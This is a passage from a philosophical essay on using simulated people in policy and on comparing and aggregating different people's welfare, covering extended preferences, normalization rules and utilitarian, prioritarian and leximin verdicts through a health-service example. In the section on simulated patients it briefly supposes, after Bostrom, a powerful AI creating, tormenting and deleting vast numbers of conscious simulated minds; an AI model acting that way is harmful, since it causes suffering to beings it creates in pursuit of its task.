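In *We Need Strong Preconditions For Using Simulations In Policy*, Luo, Arora and Guirado (2026) argue that governments should not simulate populations without their participation. They distinguish a subject, whose behavior others observe and model, from a participant, who helps decide which options to consider and which outcomes to measure. A simulated patient can answer a health service's questions about the options it lists, but consulting a real patient also allows them to object that the list should have included home visits.

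Luo and colleagues give two kinds of reasons. One is that affected people notice mistakes that technical reviewers miss, because they know how people in their community behave. The other concerns power. A policy involves choices between competing values, and a simulation can make these look like technical questions that only its builders can answer. If the policy then does harm, the developer, the agency that ordered the simulation and the official who relied on it can all blame one another. The same simulation of immigrants could also help a government design better services for them or find the most effective way to drive them out.

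Better models would weaken the first reason but not the second. Even if a model predicted Ben's objections perfectly, Ben would not have agreed to anything, and he could not hold the model to account. Wang and colleagues connect simulation to a long history of speaking for other people. They give the example of autism, where caretakers and relatives have often pressed for medical treatment while autistic people asked for accommodations and less stigma.

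Real participation, however, is often narrow. Few people have time to study dozens of proposals, so elections offer them in bundles. Gudiño-Rosero (2026), in *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, explores whether a personal digital twin could help each citizen take part in more decisions. He used data from Brazil's 2022 presidential election on volunteers' choices between pairs of proposals, drawn from 67 in the programs of Lula and Bolsonaro. Language models fine-tuned on some of these choices predicted the rest better than a rule that people always side with the candidate who shares their political orientation. Adding predicted preferences to a sample of real ones also gave a better estimate of what all the participants wanted.

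Always following one's candidate is a crude rule, so beating it doesn't show that a twin should vote on anyone's behalf. The finding about samples is more useful, because the model fills gaps in what people have said without replacing the people themselves. Models can also help people speak for themselves. *The Almost Intelligent Revolution* (2026) notes that complicated official language keeps some stakeholders out of public decisions, and that a model could help them understand it and reply, though it may introduce biases.

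Simulation can also be useful before a consultation begins. According to *Beyond the Townhall* (2026), a simulated audience can suggest questions the public might ask, such as questions about cost, even though nobody has shown that it reproduces the breadth of real people's preferences. Jang and colleagues likewise recommend using models to bring out arguments rather than to stand in for a public, which seems right for now. The health service could use simulated patients to find gaps in its plans and then put the improved plans to real patients, who can reject them.

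### Could a simulated patient suffer?

Simulations could also do harm by being too accurate, a risk that the philosopher Nick Bostrom called "mind crime" in *Superintelligence* (2014). A very detailed simulation of a human mind might itself be conscious. A powerful AI system trying to understand people could then create huge numbers of such minds, put them through painful situations and delete them when it had learned enough.

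Whether a computer could have experiences depends on what consciousness requires. Some philosophers think that any system organized in the right way would have them, whatever it is made of. Others think that experience depends on living tissue, or on something else a computer lacks, so simulating an illness on a computer would not cause any pain.

Predicting what someone will say doesn't seem to require anything so detailed. Park and colleagues also tried decision trees, a simple statistical method, which learned from other participants' answers to the same questions. The trees matched 72.6 percent of participants' answers and the language model matched 72.8 percent, though hardly anyone would think that decision trees suffer.

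The concern is more serious for a judge on Firth's model, who has to grasp as vividly as possible what Ben's illness is like. If a machine could do that only by recreating the experience, the simulated Ben would also be a stakeholder, and he would suffer because of the decision to simulate him. A service that ran thousands of copies of him to choose between three programs might cause more suffering than any of the programs could relieve. This is a reason to use the least detailed simulation that predicts well enough.

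## Comparing people by asking whose life one would rather have

Even perfect predictions of everyone's answers would not tell the health service whether Ana under Z is better off than Ben under Y.

This is a problem for anyone who thinks that a person's life goes better to the extent that she gets what she prefers. A hedonist can compare how much pleasure two people feel, and someone who thinks that health and friendship are good for everyone can compare how much of each they have. But a preference theorist has only each person's separate ranking of outcomes. Yet some comparisons between people are obviously true. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Donald gives five dollars towards a mosquito net, and he loses much less than the child who sleeps under it can expect to gain.

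One solution is to use extended preferences, which already include comparisons between people. Suppose Makena prefers meat and Laurence prefers fish. Makena can rank not only her own meals but also being Laurence and eating either food. If she would rather be Laurence eating fish than herself eating fish, her ranking contains a level comparison between the two of them. If she also has preferences between gambles over these outcomes, we can work out unit comparisons, as Harsanyi did for his observer.

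Mongin discusses a harder case from Amartya Sen, in which a devout Muslim and a devout Hindu might each eat pork or beef. A judge who kept her own tastes might be nearly indifferent between the two meals. If she takes on each man's faith, she will rank beef above pork for the Muslim and pork above beef for the Hindu, as the acceptance principle requires. She still has to decide whether it is worse to be a Muslim who has eaten pork or a Hindu who has eaten beef. She can't decide that from either man's preferences about his own meals, so she needs an extended preference.

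### The case for a shared ranking of lives

Suppose you would rather be Ana under Y than Ben under Z, and I would rather be Ben. My preference then hardly shows that Ben is better off. Broome (1993) points out in *A cause of preference is not an object of preference* that we need some agreement before we can infer anything about well-being from extended preferences. Ideally, everyone would rank all lives alike. Harsanyi, Arrow and the French economist Serge-Christophe Kolm all argued that people must rank them alike if we describe the lives fully enough.

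Their argument starts from the idea that tastes have causes. Suppose one person would rather have a life of adventure and a taste for adventure, while another would rather have a quiet life and a taste for quiet. Something in their genes or upbringing explains the difference. Kolm proposed adding that cause to the description of the lives they are comparing. Both people then compare an adventurous life with a quiet one, where each comes with the matching taste and the upbringing that produces it. Arrow similarly counted the ability to enjoy wine as one of the goods a person receives. Once the description includes every cause of taste, nothing seems to be left that could make two people rank the lives differently.

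Broome also reconstructs the argument in symbols, with x for a person's circumstances, χ for their characteristics, and φ for all the causes acting on whoever is doing the ranking. The laws of psychology are the same for everyone, so a single function, U(x, χ; φ), represents everyone's extended preferences. Harsanyi concluded that the preferences themselves must be the same for everyone.

### Two formulas for the same preferences

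Broome's reply depends on the distinction marked by the semicolon in that function. A person has preferences about the variables before it, while the variables after it cause those preferences.

His illustration is someone whose preferences between comfort, c, and excitement, e, depend on their age, t. This function represents them:

U(c, e; t) = (t/100) log c + (1 − t/100) log e

The older you are, the more comfort matters to you. If we divide everything by t/100, we get another function:

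V(c, e; t) = log c + (100/t − 1) log e

At any given age, the division only changes the unit of measurement, so U and V represent the same preferences. The table gives their values for two lives at two ages, using natural logarithms.

| | U at 25 | U at 75 | V at 25 | V at 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comfort 60, excitement 40 | 3.79 | 3.99 | 15.16 | 5.32 |
| Comfort 40, excitement 60 | 3.99 | 3.79 | 15.97 | 5.05 |

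Both functions give the exciting life a higher value than the comfortable life at 25, and a lower value at 75. But as you age, the value of the comfortable life rises on U and falls by about two-thirds on V. Growing old in comfort would therefore make you better off if U measured how well off you are, and much worse off if V did. We can't tell from your preferences which function is right, because they are between comfort and excitement, not between ages.

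Sometimes a cause of preference is also something we have preferences about. Broome supposes that comfort is addictive, so the more you have, the more you care about it. In his example, you choose between a comfortable life and an exciting one, and you prefer whichever you are living. If we give each life the value it has for someone living it, by replacing t with the current amount of comfort, the two lives are equal on U, but on V the exciting life scores one and a half times as much as the comfortable one. Neither result represents anyone's preferences.

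Harsanyi's argument involves the same mistake. A person's education enters U(x, χ; φ) twice, once as the education she imagines having and once as the one that has shaped her. However fully we describe the imagined education, the real one will still affect how she ranks it. Kolm seems to have thought that people escape the influence of a cause by contemplating it, which Broome calls "a fantasy".

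Broome, for example, would rather be an academic with an academic's values than a financial adviser with an adviser's values, because an academic has a slight chance of contributing to knowledge. He realizes that he wouldn't care about this if he were an adviser, but he cares about it now, and he is the one ranking the two lives. He expects a financial adviser to have the opposite preference. An academic can take into account the adviser's high pay, love of high pay and the childhood that produced that love, and still not want the adviser's life.

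Broome finds another argument in Harsanyi and Arrow that doesn't depend on causes. If I had all of Ben's characteristics, nothing of me would be left, so his life would be just as good for me as it is for Ben. The same is true for you. If people prefer what would be better for them, then you and I must rank Ben's life and Ana's in the same order.

Broome accepts all of this except the assumption that people prefer what would be better for them. A preference theorist might say that a life is better for me *because* I prefer it, but then Ana would be better off than Ben because of my preference, which can hardly be true. Or she might say that rational and well-informed people happen to prefer what is better for them. Broome doubts that too, because he sees no reason to call himself or the adviser irrational or ill informed. They give different weights to knowledge and wealth, and he doubts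 there is a fact about whose life is better.

Broome is still sure that some lives are better than others, so he concludes that such comparisons must rest on something other than preferences. *Extended preferences* (Broome 1998) presents this as a refutation of "ordinalism", the view that all our information about well-being comes from preferences. His conclusion seems right. A hedonist might insist that there is a fact about whether the academic or the adviser has the better life, because one of them is happier, but she would then be comparing their happiness and would not need anyone's extended preferences.

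### Predicting a preference and having it

Mongin rejects uniformity for a different reason. In 1977, Harsanyi described a function giving the utility a person would assign to a situation if certain causes had determined their preferences. He said this function must be the same for everyone, because it depends on the basic laws of psychology. Mongin grants that people who knew those laws would agree about how far each life satisfies the person living it, but it doesn't follow that anyone wants the life with more satisfaction.

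He adapts La Fontaine's fable of the banker and the shoemaker. The banker would rather be poor and lighthearted, like the shoemaker, and the shoemaker would rather be rich and worried, like the banker. Both fully understand what each life is like, and they agree in all their predictions, including that each would like to swap, but they still want different lives.

Without uniformity, each observer i is left with an average of her own, a result Mongin calls the "Many Impartial Observers" theorem:

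w_i(x) = (1/n) Σ u_ij(x)

As before, u_ij(x) is j's utility as i assesses it. Suppose three observers accept Ana's, Ben's and Chidi's own choices between gambles and give themselves an equal chance of being each person. They disagree only about how much is at stake for each person, meaning the difference in utility between that person's best and worst programs. The table gives each observer's averages, with the utility of each person's worst program set to zero.

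| Stakes for Ana, Ben and Chidi | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 1 and 1 | **1.67** | 1.50 | 0.47 |
| 2, 1 and 1 | 0.67 | **0.90** | 0.47 |
| 2, 4 and 1 | 0.67 | 1.40 | **1.47** |

Each observer chooses a different program, and none has broken any of Harsanyi's remaining rules. Firth's ideal observers could disagree in the same way.

Pattanaik suggested applying Harsanyi's aggregation theorem to the observers themselves, which would combine their moral rankings into a weighted sum. Mongin doubts that we should settle moral disagreements with a principle about unanimity, which the theorem relies on. The theorem also doesn't determine the weights, so someone would have to decide how much each observer counts.

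### Greaves and Lederman's trilemma

A preference theorist might give up uniformity and keep only the acceptance principle. People could then disagree about whether Olga is better off than Neil, as long as they ranked Olga's possible lives as she does and Neil's as he does. Greaves and Lederman argue that the theorist needs people to agree at least on these rankings.

Their argument is abstract, but two careers can illustrate it. Olga values intellectual achievement more than money, and Neil values money more. In world w, Olga is an academic and Neil is a banker, as they both want. In world z, they have swapped jobs. Suppose that everyone would also rather be detached from their work than devoted to it, though Olga and Neil care more about which job they have. If each person's own preferences determine what is better for that person, and unanimous preferences determine who is better off than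 whom, then:

1. Olga in w is better off than Olga in z, because she prefers being an academic.
2. Olga in z is better off than Neil in w, because everyone would rather be a detached banker than a devoted one.
3. Neil in w is better off than Neil in z, because he prefers being a banker.
4. Neil in z is better off than Olga in w, because everyone would rather be a detached academic than a devoted one.

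These comparisons form a cycle, so they can't all be true. The cycle arises because Olga would rather be an academic even if she had Neil's tastes, and Neil would rather be a banker even if he had hers. The acceptance principle would rule out both preferences.

Harsanyi defended the principle as respecting people's own preferences. Greaves and Lederman reply that Quinn can fully respect Petra's right to order meat because she likes it, and still prefer being Petra eating fish to being Petra eating meat. Whether the principle is true depends on what we require of a rational and fully informed person, and they argue that every option has a serious drawback.

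We could correct only factual mistakes and inconsistencies in people's preferences. If Ahmed prefers to leave home at six because he is wrong about how long it takes to reach the station, we can ignore that preference. But correcting such errors would not change Olga's mind if she thinks little of a banker's values and would rather be an academic even if she had those values. The acceptance principle is then false, and comparisons based on extended preferences may conflict with what Neil wants for himself.

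We could also require a rational person's preferences to agree with any facts about who is better off. Because Neil's preferences determine what is better for Neil, Olga would then have to accept them. But if two rational people disagree about whether Ana is better off than Ben, there can be no fact about it, since otherwise one of them would be breaking the rule. In a large country, someone will disagree about almost any such pair. If even one rational and informed person thinks education makes a life worse, we can't say that an educated person is better off than someone whose life is otherwise the same.

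Finally, we could say that a rational person prefers one life to another *only* if it is in fact better. Everyone's rational preferences then agree, but the explanation is circular. Ana is better off than Ben because rational people would rather be Ana, and they are rational partly because their preferences match the facts about who is better off. Greaves and Lederman compare this to saying that 1 + 1 = 2 because a rational person believes it, when being rational includes having true beliefs about arithmetic. Oddly, Robert's rational preferences could also depend on whether Sarah exists, even if he has no concern for her, because his preferences have to match hers.

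Greaves and Lederman recommend that preference theorists find another way to compare people. These theorists could try to derive a common scale from each person's own ranking, using a rule for rescaling utilities. Or they could hold that some desires are simply stronger than others, as when one child wants an extra scoop of ice cream more than another child does.

The trilemma is a strong objection to basing comparisons on preferences alone. Someone who thinks education is good for people whatever they think of it can disregard the person who considers it a curse. But she is then basing her comparison on a view about what is good for people rather than on extended preferences.

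### Combining different rankings of lives

If people rank lives differently, perhaps we can combine their rankings, as an election combines voters' rankings of candidates. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Aggregating extended preferences*, show that this leads to a problem closely related to Arrow's impossibility theorem. Arrow considered rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into one complete and consistent ranking. He proved that no such rule can meet three conditions:

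- If everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks higher in the combined ranking.
- The order of two options in the combined ranking depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single person's ranking always decides the result.

Some of Arrow's requirements are too strong for comparing lives. There may be no fact about whether Olga or Neil is better off, so the combined ranking doesn't have to be complete. The rule also doesn't have to handle rankings that no rational person could have. Greaves and Lederman drop both requirements and still prove what they call the Spinelessness Theorem. Suppose the rule treats everyone alike, except that it may give Annie's preferences extra weight when the question is what would be better for Annie. If rational rankings can also vary enough, the combined ranking never places one life above another when even one person has the opposite preference,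 so almost no two people are comparable.

Asking how strongly each person prefers one life to another doesn't help, because each person's utilities are on their own scale. To weigh Olga's strong preference against Neil's mild one, we would have to compare strengths of preference between people, and we were supposed to use extended preferences to make that comparison.

Greaves and Lederman suggest dropping the condition that the order of two lives depends only on how people rank those two. The Borda rule, for example, gives each life points for its place in each person's ranking. But if we are willing to count places, we could count them in ordinary preferences and call Ana and Ben equally well off when both get their second choice. Then we wouldn't need extended preferences.

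Greaves and Lederman think a version of the Kemeny–Young rule is more promising. It selects the ranking that contradicts the fewest individual judgments about pairs of lives. If two people rank three lives A, B, C and a third person ranks them C, B, A, the rule selects A, B, C, which contradicts only the third person's three judgments, so the third person has no veto. Because the rule ignores strength of preference, they treat it only as a starting point.

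A government might reasonably use a rule like this as an official standard, but it is harder to believe that such a count *makes* one person better off than another. If enough people who loved money were born, bankers could become better off than academics without any change in the life of a banker or an academic.

### Adler's sympathetic spectators

The legal scholar Matthew Adler accepts that people rank lives differently, and tries to rebuild Harsanyi's account with sympathy in place of empathy. Harsanyi asked an observer, whom Adler calls a spectator, to imagine herself as other people. Adler (2014) argues in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons* that this was a mistake, because she can't take on every attribute that matters without becoming someone else. A spectator born in 1980, for instance, could not have been born in the first century BC.

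An impartial spectator may also prefer a life for reasons unrelated to how good it is for the person living it. Gandjour (2024), in *Perspectives on interpersonal utility comparisons*, quotes Adler's example of five people whose incomes range from $20,000 to $100,000. The spectator might not care which of them she is, because the distribution of income is the same whichever person she is, but her indifference doesn't show that the poorest is as well off as the richest.

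Adler's spectator asks which program she would prefer if she cared about Ana without reservation, rather than imagining being Ana. She can use everything she knows about Ana, including when Ana was born. To compare Ana with Ben, she relies on her own judgments of how well off they are. Since other spectators may judge differently, Adler derives his comparisons from many sympathetic spectators and allows that some pairs of people may not be comparable.

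How many comparisons remain depends on how he combines the spectators' rankings. In 2012 he recommended a rule on which one life is at least as good as another only if everyone ranks it so. Greaves and Lederman point out that this rule gives everyone a veto from the start. Sympathy might reduce disagreement by excluding irrelevant reasons, but some disagreement would remain. Olga and Neil could both care deeply about the same niece and want different careers for her.

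Sympathy also doesn't guarantee respect for what the other person wants. A parent who makes a child eat spinach may be acting entirely out of concern for the child. Adler's spectator considers Ana's preferences but doesn't have to treat them as decisive, so she may violate the acceptance principle. Adler can avoid this by limiting the spectator to non-paternalistic concern, and he thinks she will then rank the programs as Ana does. Gandjour objects that we still can't use the account to compare the strength of Ana's and Ben's preferences. Adler does intend it to cover gains and losses, but the spectator would have to judge their relative size herself.

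A preference theorist still can't use this account, because its comparisons between people rest on beliefs about well-being. Greaves and Lederman argue that she also can't reply that preferences are just beliefs about what is better, because being better off would then consist in believing that one is better off. Perhaps all it takes to be cool is for people to think you are, but being well off surely doesn't work like that.

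This objection is decisive if the aim is to derive comparisons from preferences alone. It matters less to a health service that only wants careful judgments about who is worse off. Adler's method specifies whom the service's officials should think about and with what attitude, but it assumes that they can already make such judgments.

### A machine that could predict every preference

If a language model were given all the psychological laws Harsanyi hoped for, it could predict how Ana ranks the programs, whether the banker would like to be the shoemaker, and how Olga would rank a thousand lives after studying them all. Any other model given the same laws and facts would make the same predictions.

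But if the health service asked which of two patients was better off, these predictions would not be enough to answer. The model could report how many people would rather be the first patient, or it could give its own ranking. That ranking would also have causes, such as the text the model had learned from, the answers its developers had rewarded and the wording of the question. In Broome's notation, these causes belong after the semicolon. Even if the developers listed all of them in the prompt and asked the model to allow for them, the causes would still have shaped the model that read the list.

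So the model would be one more impartial observer, with its own row in the table of stakes. A thousand copies of it might well agree, but because the same training would have shaped them all, their agreement would be no evidence that everyone must rank lives the same way.

The model could still help the service by estimating what stakes different members of the public would assign to Ana, Ben and Chidi, and how often each program would win as a result. If X won on nearly everyone's figures, the officials might not need to decide whose figures were right. If the public were as divided as the three observers, the officials would have to choose a rule for combining the rankings. The model could apply whichever rule they chose, but could not derive it from its predictions.

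## Putting different people's welfare on one scale

Before a machine can add up everyone's welfare, its builder has to decide how many steps on Ben's scale equal one step on Ana's, and it is easy to do this without noticing. *Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) describes a method for learning how much weight each stakeholder gives to different criteria for allocating donor hearts. The method treats each person's weights as a vector, rescales every vector to the same length, and averages them. This rescaling is a normalization, a rule for adjusting people's figures so that we can add them. The paper also mentions the option of making each person's weights add up to one instead.

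The two rules can give different results from the same stakeholders' answers. Suppose one stakeholder cares only about years of life gained, and another cares equally about years gained and time spent waiting. If each person's weights form an arrow of length one, they are (1, 0) and (0.71, 0.71), so on average years gained count 2.4 times as much as waiting. If each person's weights add up to one, they are (1, 0) and (0.5, 0.5), so years gained count three times as much.

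### Is there anything to measure?

The economist Lionel Robbins doubted that anyone could ever determine the correct scale by observation. In a 1938 comment, *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he wrote that the assumption that people have equal capacities for satisfaction rests "upon ethical principle rather than scientific demonstration". He didn't want economists to stop making such comparisons, and he thought his disagreement with his colleague Roy Harrod had little practical importance. But according to *Welfare Economics and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, most economists came to share his belief that other minds are inscrutable.

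If we don't compare different people's welfare, Arrow's conditions can't all hold, even when we derive each person's utilities from gambles. Blackorby and Bossert describe this result, which is Amartya Sen's extension of Arrow's theorem. It applies if we may stretch or shift each person's scale separately without affecting the verdict. So the service can't avoid this result by measuring Ana and Ben more carefully on their own scales.

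In *Approximate interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, Pivato (2010) replies to Robbins that we make some comparisons with confidence. If Zara and her family are healthy and safe while Juan and his family are suffering in a concentration camp, Zara is better off by any notion of welfare. Sen asked whether Nero gained more from the burning of Rome than all the other Romans lost.

Pivato also points out that people compare their present selves with past and future ones. Someone who says she became happier after quitting a job, or who wonders whether an education would change her for the better, is comparing minds with different tastes and beliefs. He argues that if she can do that, she can probably make some comparisons with other people. The analogy is imperfect, because she remembers her old job but has no memory of being someone else. Still, it is hard to believe that we know nothing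 about how Juan's life compares with Zara's. Robbins's doubt is much more convincing about whether Ana has three times or five times as much at stake as Ben.

### Giving everyone the same range

The simplest normalization gives each person's best option a score of 1 and their worst a score of 0. The health service already has these scores from its patients' choices between gambles. They add up to 1 for X, 2.1 for Y and 1.4 for Z, so Y ranks first.

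Economists call this rule relative utilitarianism. Karni and Weymark (2024), in *Impartiality and Relative Utilitarianism*, derive it by adding one axiom to a version of Harsanyi's aggregation theorem, which doesn't determine how much weight each person gets. They measure how strongly someone prefers one option to another by the difference between their 0-to-1 scores. For example, Ana's preference for X over Y has a strength of 0.4 if moving from Y to X is worth as much to her as a 40-percentage-point increase in her chance of getting her best outcome rather than her worst.

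The new axiom, impartiality, requires us to treat two options as equally good when two people have opposite preferences of equal strength and everyone else is indifferent. One person's weighted gain must then cancel the other's weighted loss, and since the gain and loss are the same size, the weights must be equal. Applying this to every pair of people gives everyone the same weight.

(The theorem also assumes that for each person there are two gambles that only that person cares about. Three programs are too few for this when there are three patients, so the service could use the rule but couldn't yet cite the theorem in its defense.)

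Karni and Weymark acknowledge that their result depends mostly on the measure of strength. They call their arguments for this measure contentious and, citing Robbins, present it as a normative judgment. The rule treats people as if they had equal capacities for well-being, whether or not they do.

Although the 0-to-1 scores favor Y, X produces more welfare if Ana's stakes are more than 3.75 times as large as Ben's and Chidi's, as they are on the common scale. A service that picks Y because of the 0-to-1 scores may be acting fairly, but it can't claim to have found the program that does the most good.

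MacAskill, Cotton-Barratt and Ord, in *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, distinguish three possible defenses of such a rule: that people's ranges really are equal, that fairness requires us to treat them as equal, or that there is no fact about how they compare and equal ranges are a reasonable compromise. The fairness defense has some appeal, because equal ranges prevent one person with extremely strong preferences from deciding everything, and nobody gains influence by exaggerating how much they care. But the rule can also be unfair. If the programs differed for Chidi only in how far he had to walk from the car park, his scores would still run from 0 to 1, just like those of a patient whose life was at stake.

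### Adding an option nobody would choose

Suppose an official adds a fourth program, W, which would be disastrous for Ana and Chidi and exactly as bad as X for Ben. W becomes the new zero for Ana and Chidi, and it is so bad for them that their scores for the original programs now all lie between 0.8 and 1. Ben's scores don't change.

| | X | Y | Z | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 1 | 0.92 | 0.8 | 0 |
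| Ben | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| Chidi | 0.8 | 1 | 0.88 | 0 |
| Total | 1.8 | 2.42 | **2.68** | 0 |

Now Z wins, although X, Y and Z would affect everyone as before. The differences between these three options have shrunk to a fifth of their former size for Ana and Chidi but not for Ben, so Ben's preferences among them now count five times as much relative to theirs. An official who wanted Z could therefore get it by adding a terrible option to the proposals.

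Karni and Weymark acknowledge that adding an option can reverse the ranking of two others, and compare their rule to the Borda rule in this respect. Sen's result explains why the problem is hard to avoid. Scoring everyone from 0 to 1 erases any differences in how we originally scaled their utilities, so the rule has to break one of Arrow's conditions. The one it breaks is the requirement that the order of two options depend only on how people rank those two.

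### Equal say

MacAskill and colleagues mainly study how to act when we are unsure which moral theory is true, but they think their arguments also apply to people. They object to equal ranges because only the best and worst options affect the scale. Suppose Femi gives five of ten programs 1 and the other five 0, while Greta gives one program 1, another 0, and the other eight 0.5. Most pairs of programs differ by a full point for Femi, but for Greta most don't differ at all, so Femi has far more influence.

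They prefer to give everyone the same variance, a measure of how spread out all of a person's scores are. This would stretch Greta's range to about 2.2 times Femi's. They argue that someone who is indifferent between all the options has no influence on the total, and suggest that a person's "say" is the distance between her utilities and complete indifference. Equal say means equal variance if we plot her utilities as a point in space and measure that distance in a straight line, but it means equal ranges if we measure the distance by the largest difference on any one option. They find the straight-line measure more natural and also argue for variance on the basis of voting power, but they only tentatively conclude that variance is best.

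Equal variance doesn't help the health service, because it too selects Y from the original list and Z once W is added. It also has a weakness that equal ranges lack, since listing Z ten times would change people's variances but not their ranges. *Intertheoretic utility comparison examples*, a post on the Alignment Forum (a website for AI safety research), includes among its tests of normalization rules whether adding copies of an option makes a difference.

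Both rules can also rank options in a cycle if we recalculate the scores for every new list. With only two options, each person gives one of them 1 and the other 0, so adding up the scores is the same as majority voting. Suppose three patients rank the programs X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. Then X beats Y, Y beats Z, and Z beats X, each by two to one.

MacAskill and colleagues avoid this by fixing the scales over all the choices a person might ever face, which they admit is much harder in practice. Matthew Adler's "high-low" method, described in *Well-Being Measurement* (Adler and Decancq 2021), is a more manageable version. A judge picks one very good and one very bad set of life conditions and assumes that everyone would be equally well off in each. If the good one is worth 20 on the common scale and the bad one 0, Ana's score for X is 15/20 = 0.75 and Ben's is 2/20 = 0.1. The totals are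 1 for X, 0.975 for Y and 0.82 for Z, so X wins, and adding W doesn't change these scores. But the judge has to choose the two fixed points, and people may not be equally well off in them. For example, wealth and perfect health might do less for a monk than for Ana.

### Choosing a common unit

We could look for a change that is worth the same to everyone and use it as a unit, instead of matching the ends of people's scales. In *Interpersonally Comparable Utility*, Caradonna and Raines (2026) work out when such a unit exists. They show that, for gambles over money, Harsanyi's weighted sum, relative utilitarianism and a rule that adds the logarithms of people's utilities differ only in the unit they use. We need a further economic or moral reason to choose among them.

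The health service example shows how much depends on this choice. Ana, Ben and Chidi would all rather have Y for certain than a lottery between X and Z with roughly even odds. The service could therefore count getting Y instead of the lottery as a gain of one unit for each of them. With a 59 percent chance of X, the lottery is worth 0.59 to Ana and Y is worth 0.6. Her gain is then 0.01, and her full range, from Z to X, is 100 times as large. The table shows the results for slightly different odds.

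| Lottery used to define the unit | Ranges for Ana, Ben and Chidi | Winner |
|---|---|---|
| 59% X, 41% Z | 100, 11 and 1.2 | X |
| 55% X, 45% Z | 20, 20 and 1.2 | Y |
| 51% X, 49% Z | 11, 100 and 1.2 | Z |

With each unit, the same change counts equally for all three, but this kind of equal treatment is clearly not enough to make a scale fair.

Welfare can also be measured in money, a more familiar unit. Adler and Decancq start from the principle that two people with the same life conditions and the same preferences are equally well off. This is hard to deny, but it doesn't cover Ana and Ben, who differ in both. One way to extend it is to compare people's equivalent incomes. A person's equivalent income is the income that would make them exactly as satisfied in perfect health as they are now. If Ben earns $30,000 and would accept an income as low as $18,000 to be in perfect health, his equivalent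 income is $18,000. If Chidi earns $24,000 and would accept no less than $20,000, he counts as better off than Ben, although he earns less.

This measure respects each person's own view of how much health matters, and it is easy to understand. But someone has to choose perfect health as the reference point, and the measure doesn't show how intensely people feel. Adding up equivalent incomes is also risky. A gain worth $5,000 to Ana would outweigh one worth $2,000 to Ben, even if she would hardly notice the money and he would have to give up heating. Paul Samuelson, who helped develop money measures of this kind, called adding them up a "perversion". Caradonna and Raines give an example in which adding up money measures ranks two tax reforms in the opposite order from adding up utilities in a common unit. In their example, taking logarithms makes the money measures comparable, so that equal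 *percentage* gains count equally. That seems better for Ben, but it is also a choice of unit.

### Asking people how they feel

A hedonist could skip preferences and ask people how satisfied they are on a scale from 1 to 10. Such surveys are cheap, and many governments already run them. But we don't know whether Ana's 7 means the same as Ben's. People also adapt to their circumstances, so if Ben has grown used to his illness, he may report a 7 and get less help than someone who complains more.

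In the nineteenth century, the economist Francis Edgeworth proposed using the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice as the unit of welfare. These increases can at least be counted, but someone who notices finer differences would then count for more, and it isn't obvious that she has more to gain. Pivato imagines a "hedometer" that measures well-being directly, but points out that we couldn't check its accuracy. Hormone levels and brain chemistry correlate with mood and might provide a crude version, but to measure welfare with them, we would first need to know what the same reading means in two different people.

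### Settling for rough comparisons

Pivato proposes making only the comparisons we can defend. He ranks combinations of a mind and its circumstances, but leaves many of them unranked against each other. One way to produce such a ranking is to collect many possible hedometers, or a jury of people with their own views, and say that Zara is better off than Juan only if all of them agree. Each hedometer or juror must satisfy the acceptance principle. A majority isn't enough, because majority rule could produce a cycle in the ranking.

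Gaps in the ranking might mean that we don't know who is better off, or that there is no answer. Pivato compares this to asking which of two distant events happened first. We might be unable to tell because our clocks are inaccurate, or because the events have no definite order, as relativity implies for some pairs. More research could fill the gaps only if there is an answer to find.

Sen had applied a similar idea to gains and losses. He allowed a range of weights for each person and ranked one option above another only if it had the higher total for every set of weights in the range. If the officials agree that Ben and Chidi have equal amounts at stake and that Ana has between two and eight times as much, X and Y both beat Z throughout the range. The service can then drop Z, though it can't yet choose between X and Y. Without any comparisons between people, it couldn't have ruled out Z,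 because Z is best for Ben.

This seems the most honest way to treat our uncertainty, and Pivato is right that rough comparisons are enough for many decisions, such as whether to pay for disaster relief. But the officials still have to choose which scales to allow. If they allow every possible scale, one option beats another only when nobody would lose from the change, so the service again can't decide.

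### Reporting when a verdict would change

A builder can make this choice visible by reporting which program wins on each scale, as in the table below. The table measures stakes over X, Y and Z only, and sets Chidi's at 1.

| Ben's stakes | Z wins if Ana's stakes are | Y wins if they are | X wins if they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | below 3.75 | above 3.75 |
| 2 | below 0.67 | 0.67 to 5 | above 5 |
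| 4 | below 2.33 | 2.33 to 7.5 | above 7.5 |

Once the officials have chosen a row, they need only the right column for Ana, not an exact figure. Adding W to the list wouldn't change the table.

The report should also include how much the service would lose by choosing wrongly. With Ben's and Chidi's stakes both at 1, choosing X would lose 0.3 units of welfare if Ana's are really 3, while choosing Y would lose 1.3 if hers are really 7. Officials who thought 3 and 7 equally likely would have a reason to choose X if they wanted the largest total welfare.

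## From everyone's welfare to one verdict

Suppose the health service's judge fully understands Ana, Ben and Chidi, cares about them equally, and knows that their figures on the common scale are correct. She still has to choose a program, and three rules that many people find reasonable would each lead her to a different one.

| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Welfare of Ana, Ben and Chidi | 15, 2 and 3 | 13, 2.5 and 4 | 10, 3 and 3.4 |
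| Sum | **20** | 19.5 | 16.4 |
| Sum of square roots | 7.02 | **7.19** | 6.74 |
| Lowest figure | 2 | 2.5 | **3** |

Utilitarians add up the figures. Prioritarians want to give the badly off extra weight, and adding the square roots of the figures does this. Switching from X to Y takes 2 units from Ana and gives Ben and Chidi only 1.5 between them, so the sum falls. But the sum of the square roots rises, because Ana loses 0.27 and the other two together gain 0.43. The last row shows leximin, which ranks options by how well off the worst-off person is, breaking ties by the next worst-off, and so on. Ben is the worst off under every program, so leximin chooses the one that is best for him.

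A judge could follow any of these rules without misunderstanding anybody or caring less about one patient than another.

### Why the judge needs some comparison

Economists have narrowed the choice by working out what information each rule requires. Without comparisons between people, Arrow's conditions can't all hold, even if we measure each person's utility precisely on their own scale. Blackorby and Bossert explain why the precision doesn't help. When we compare two programs, we can shift and stretch a person's scale to turn their two figures into any other two in the same order. Ana's 15 and 13 could just as well be 100 and 0, so we know only which program she prefers.

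If we also want to treat everyone alike, no rule is left. The three patients whose majority votes form a cycle rank the programs X, Y, Z; Y, Z, X; and Z, X, Y. On each pair, two patients agree and the third disagrees. Since we can't consider how much anyone has at stake, we have to settle all three pairs the same way.

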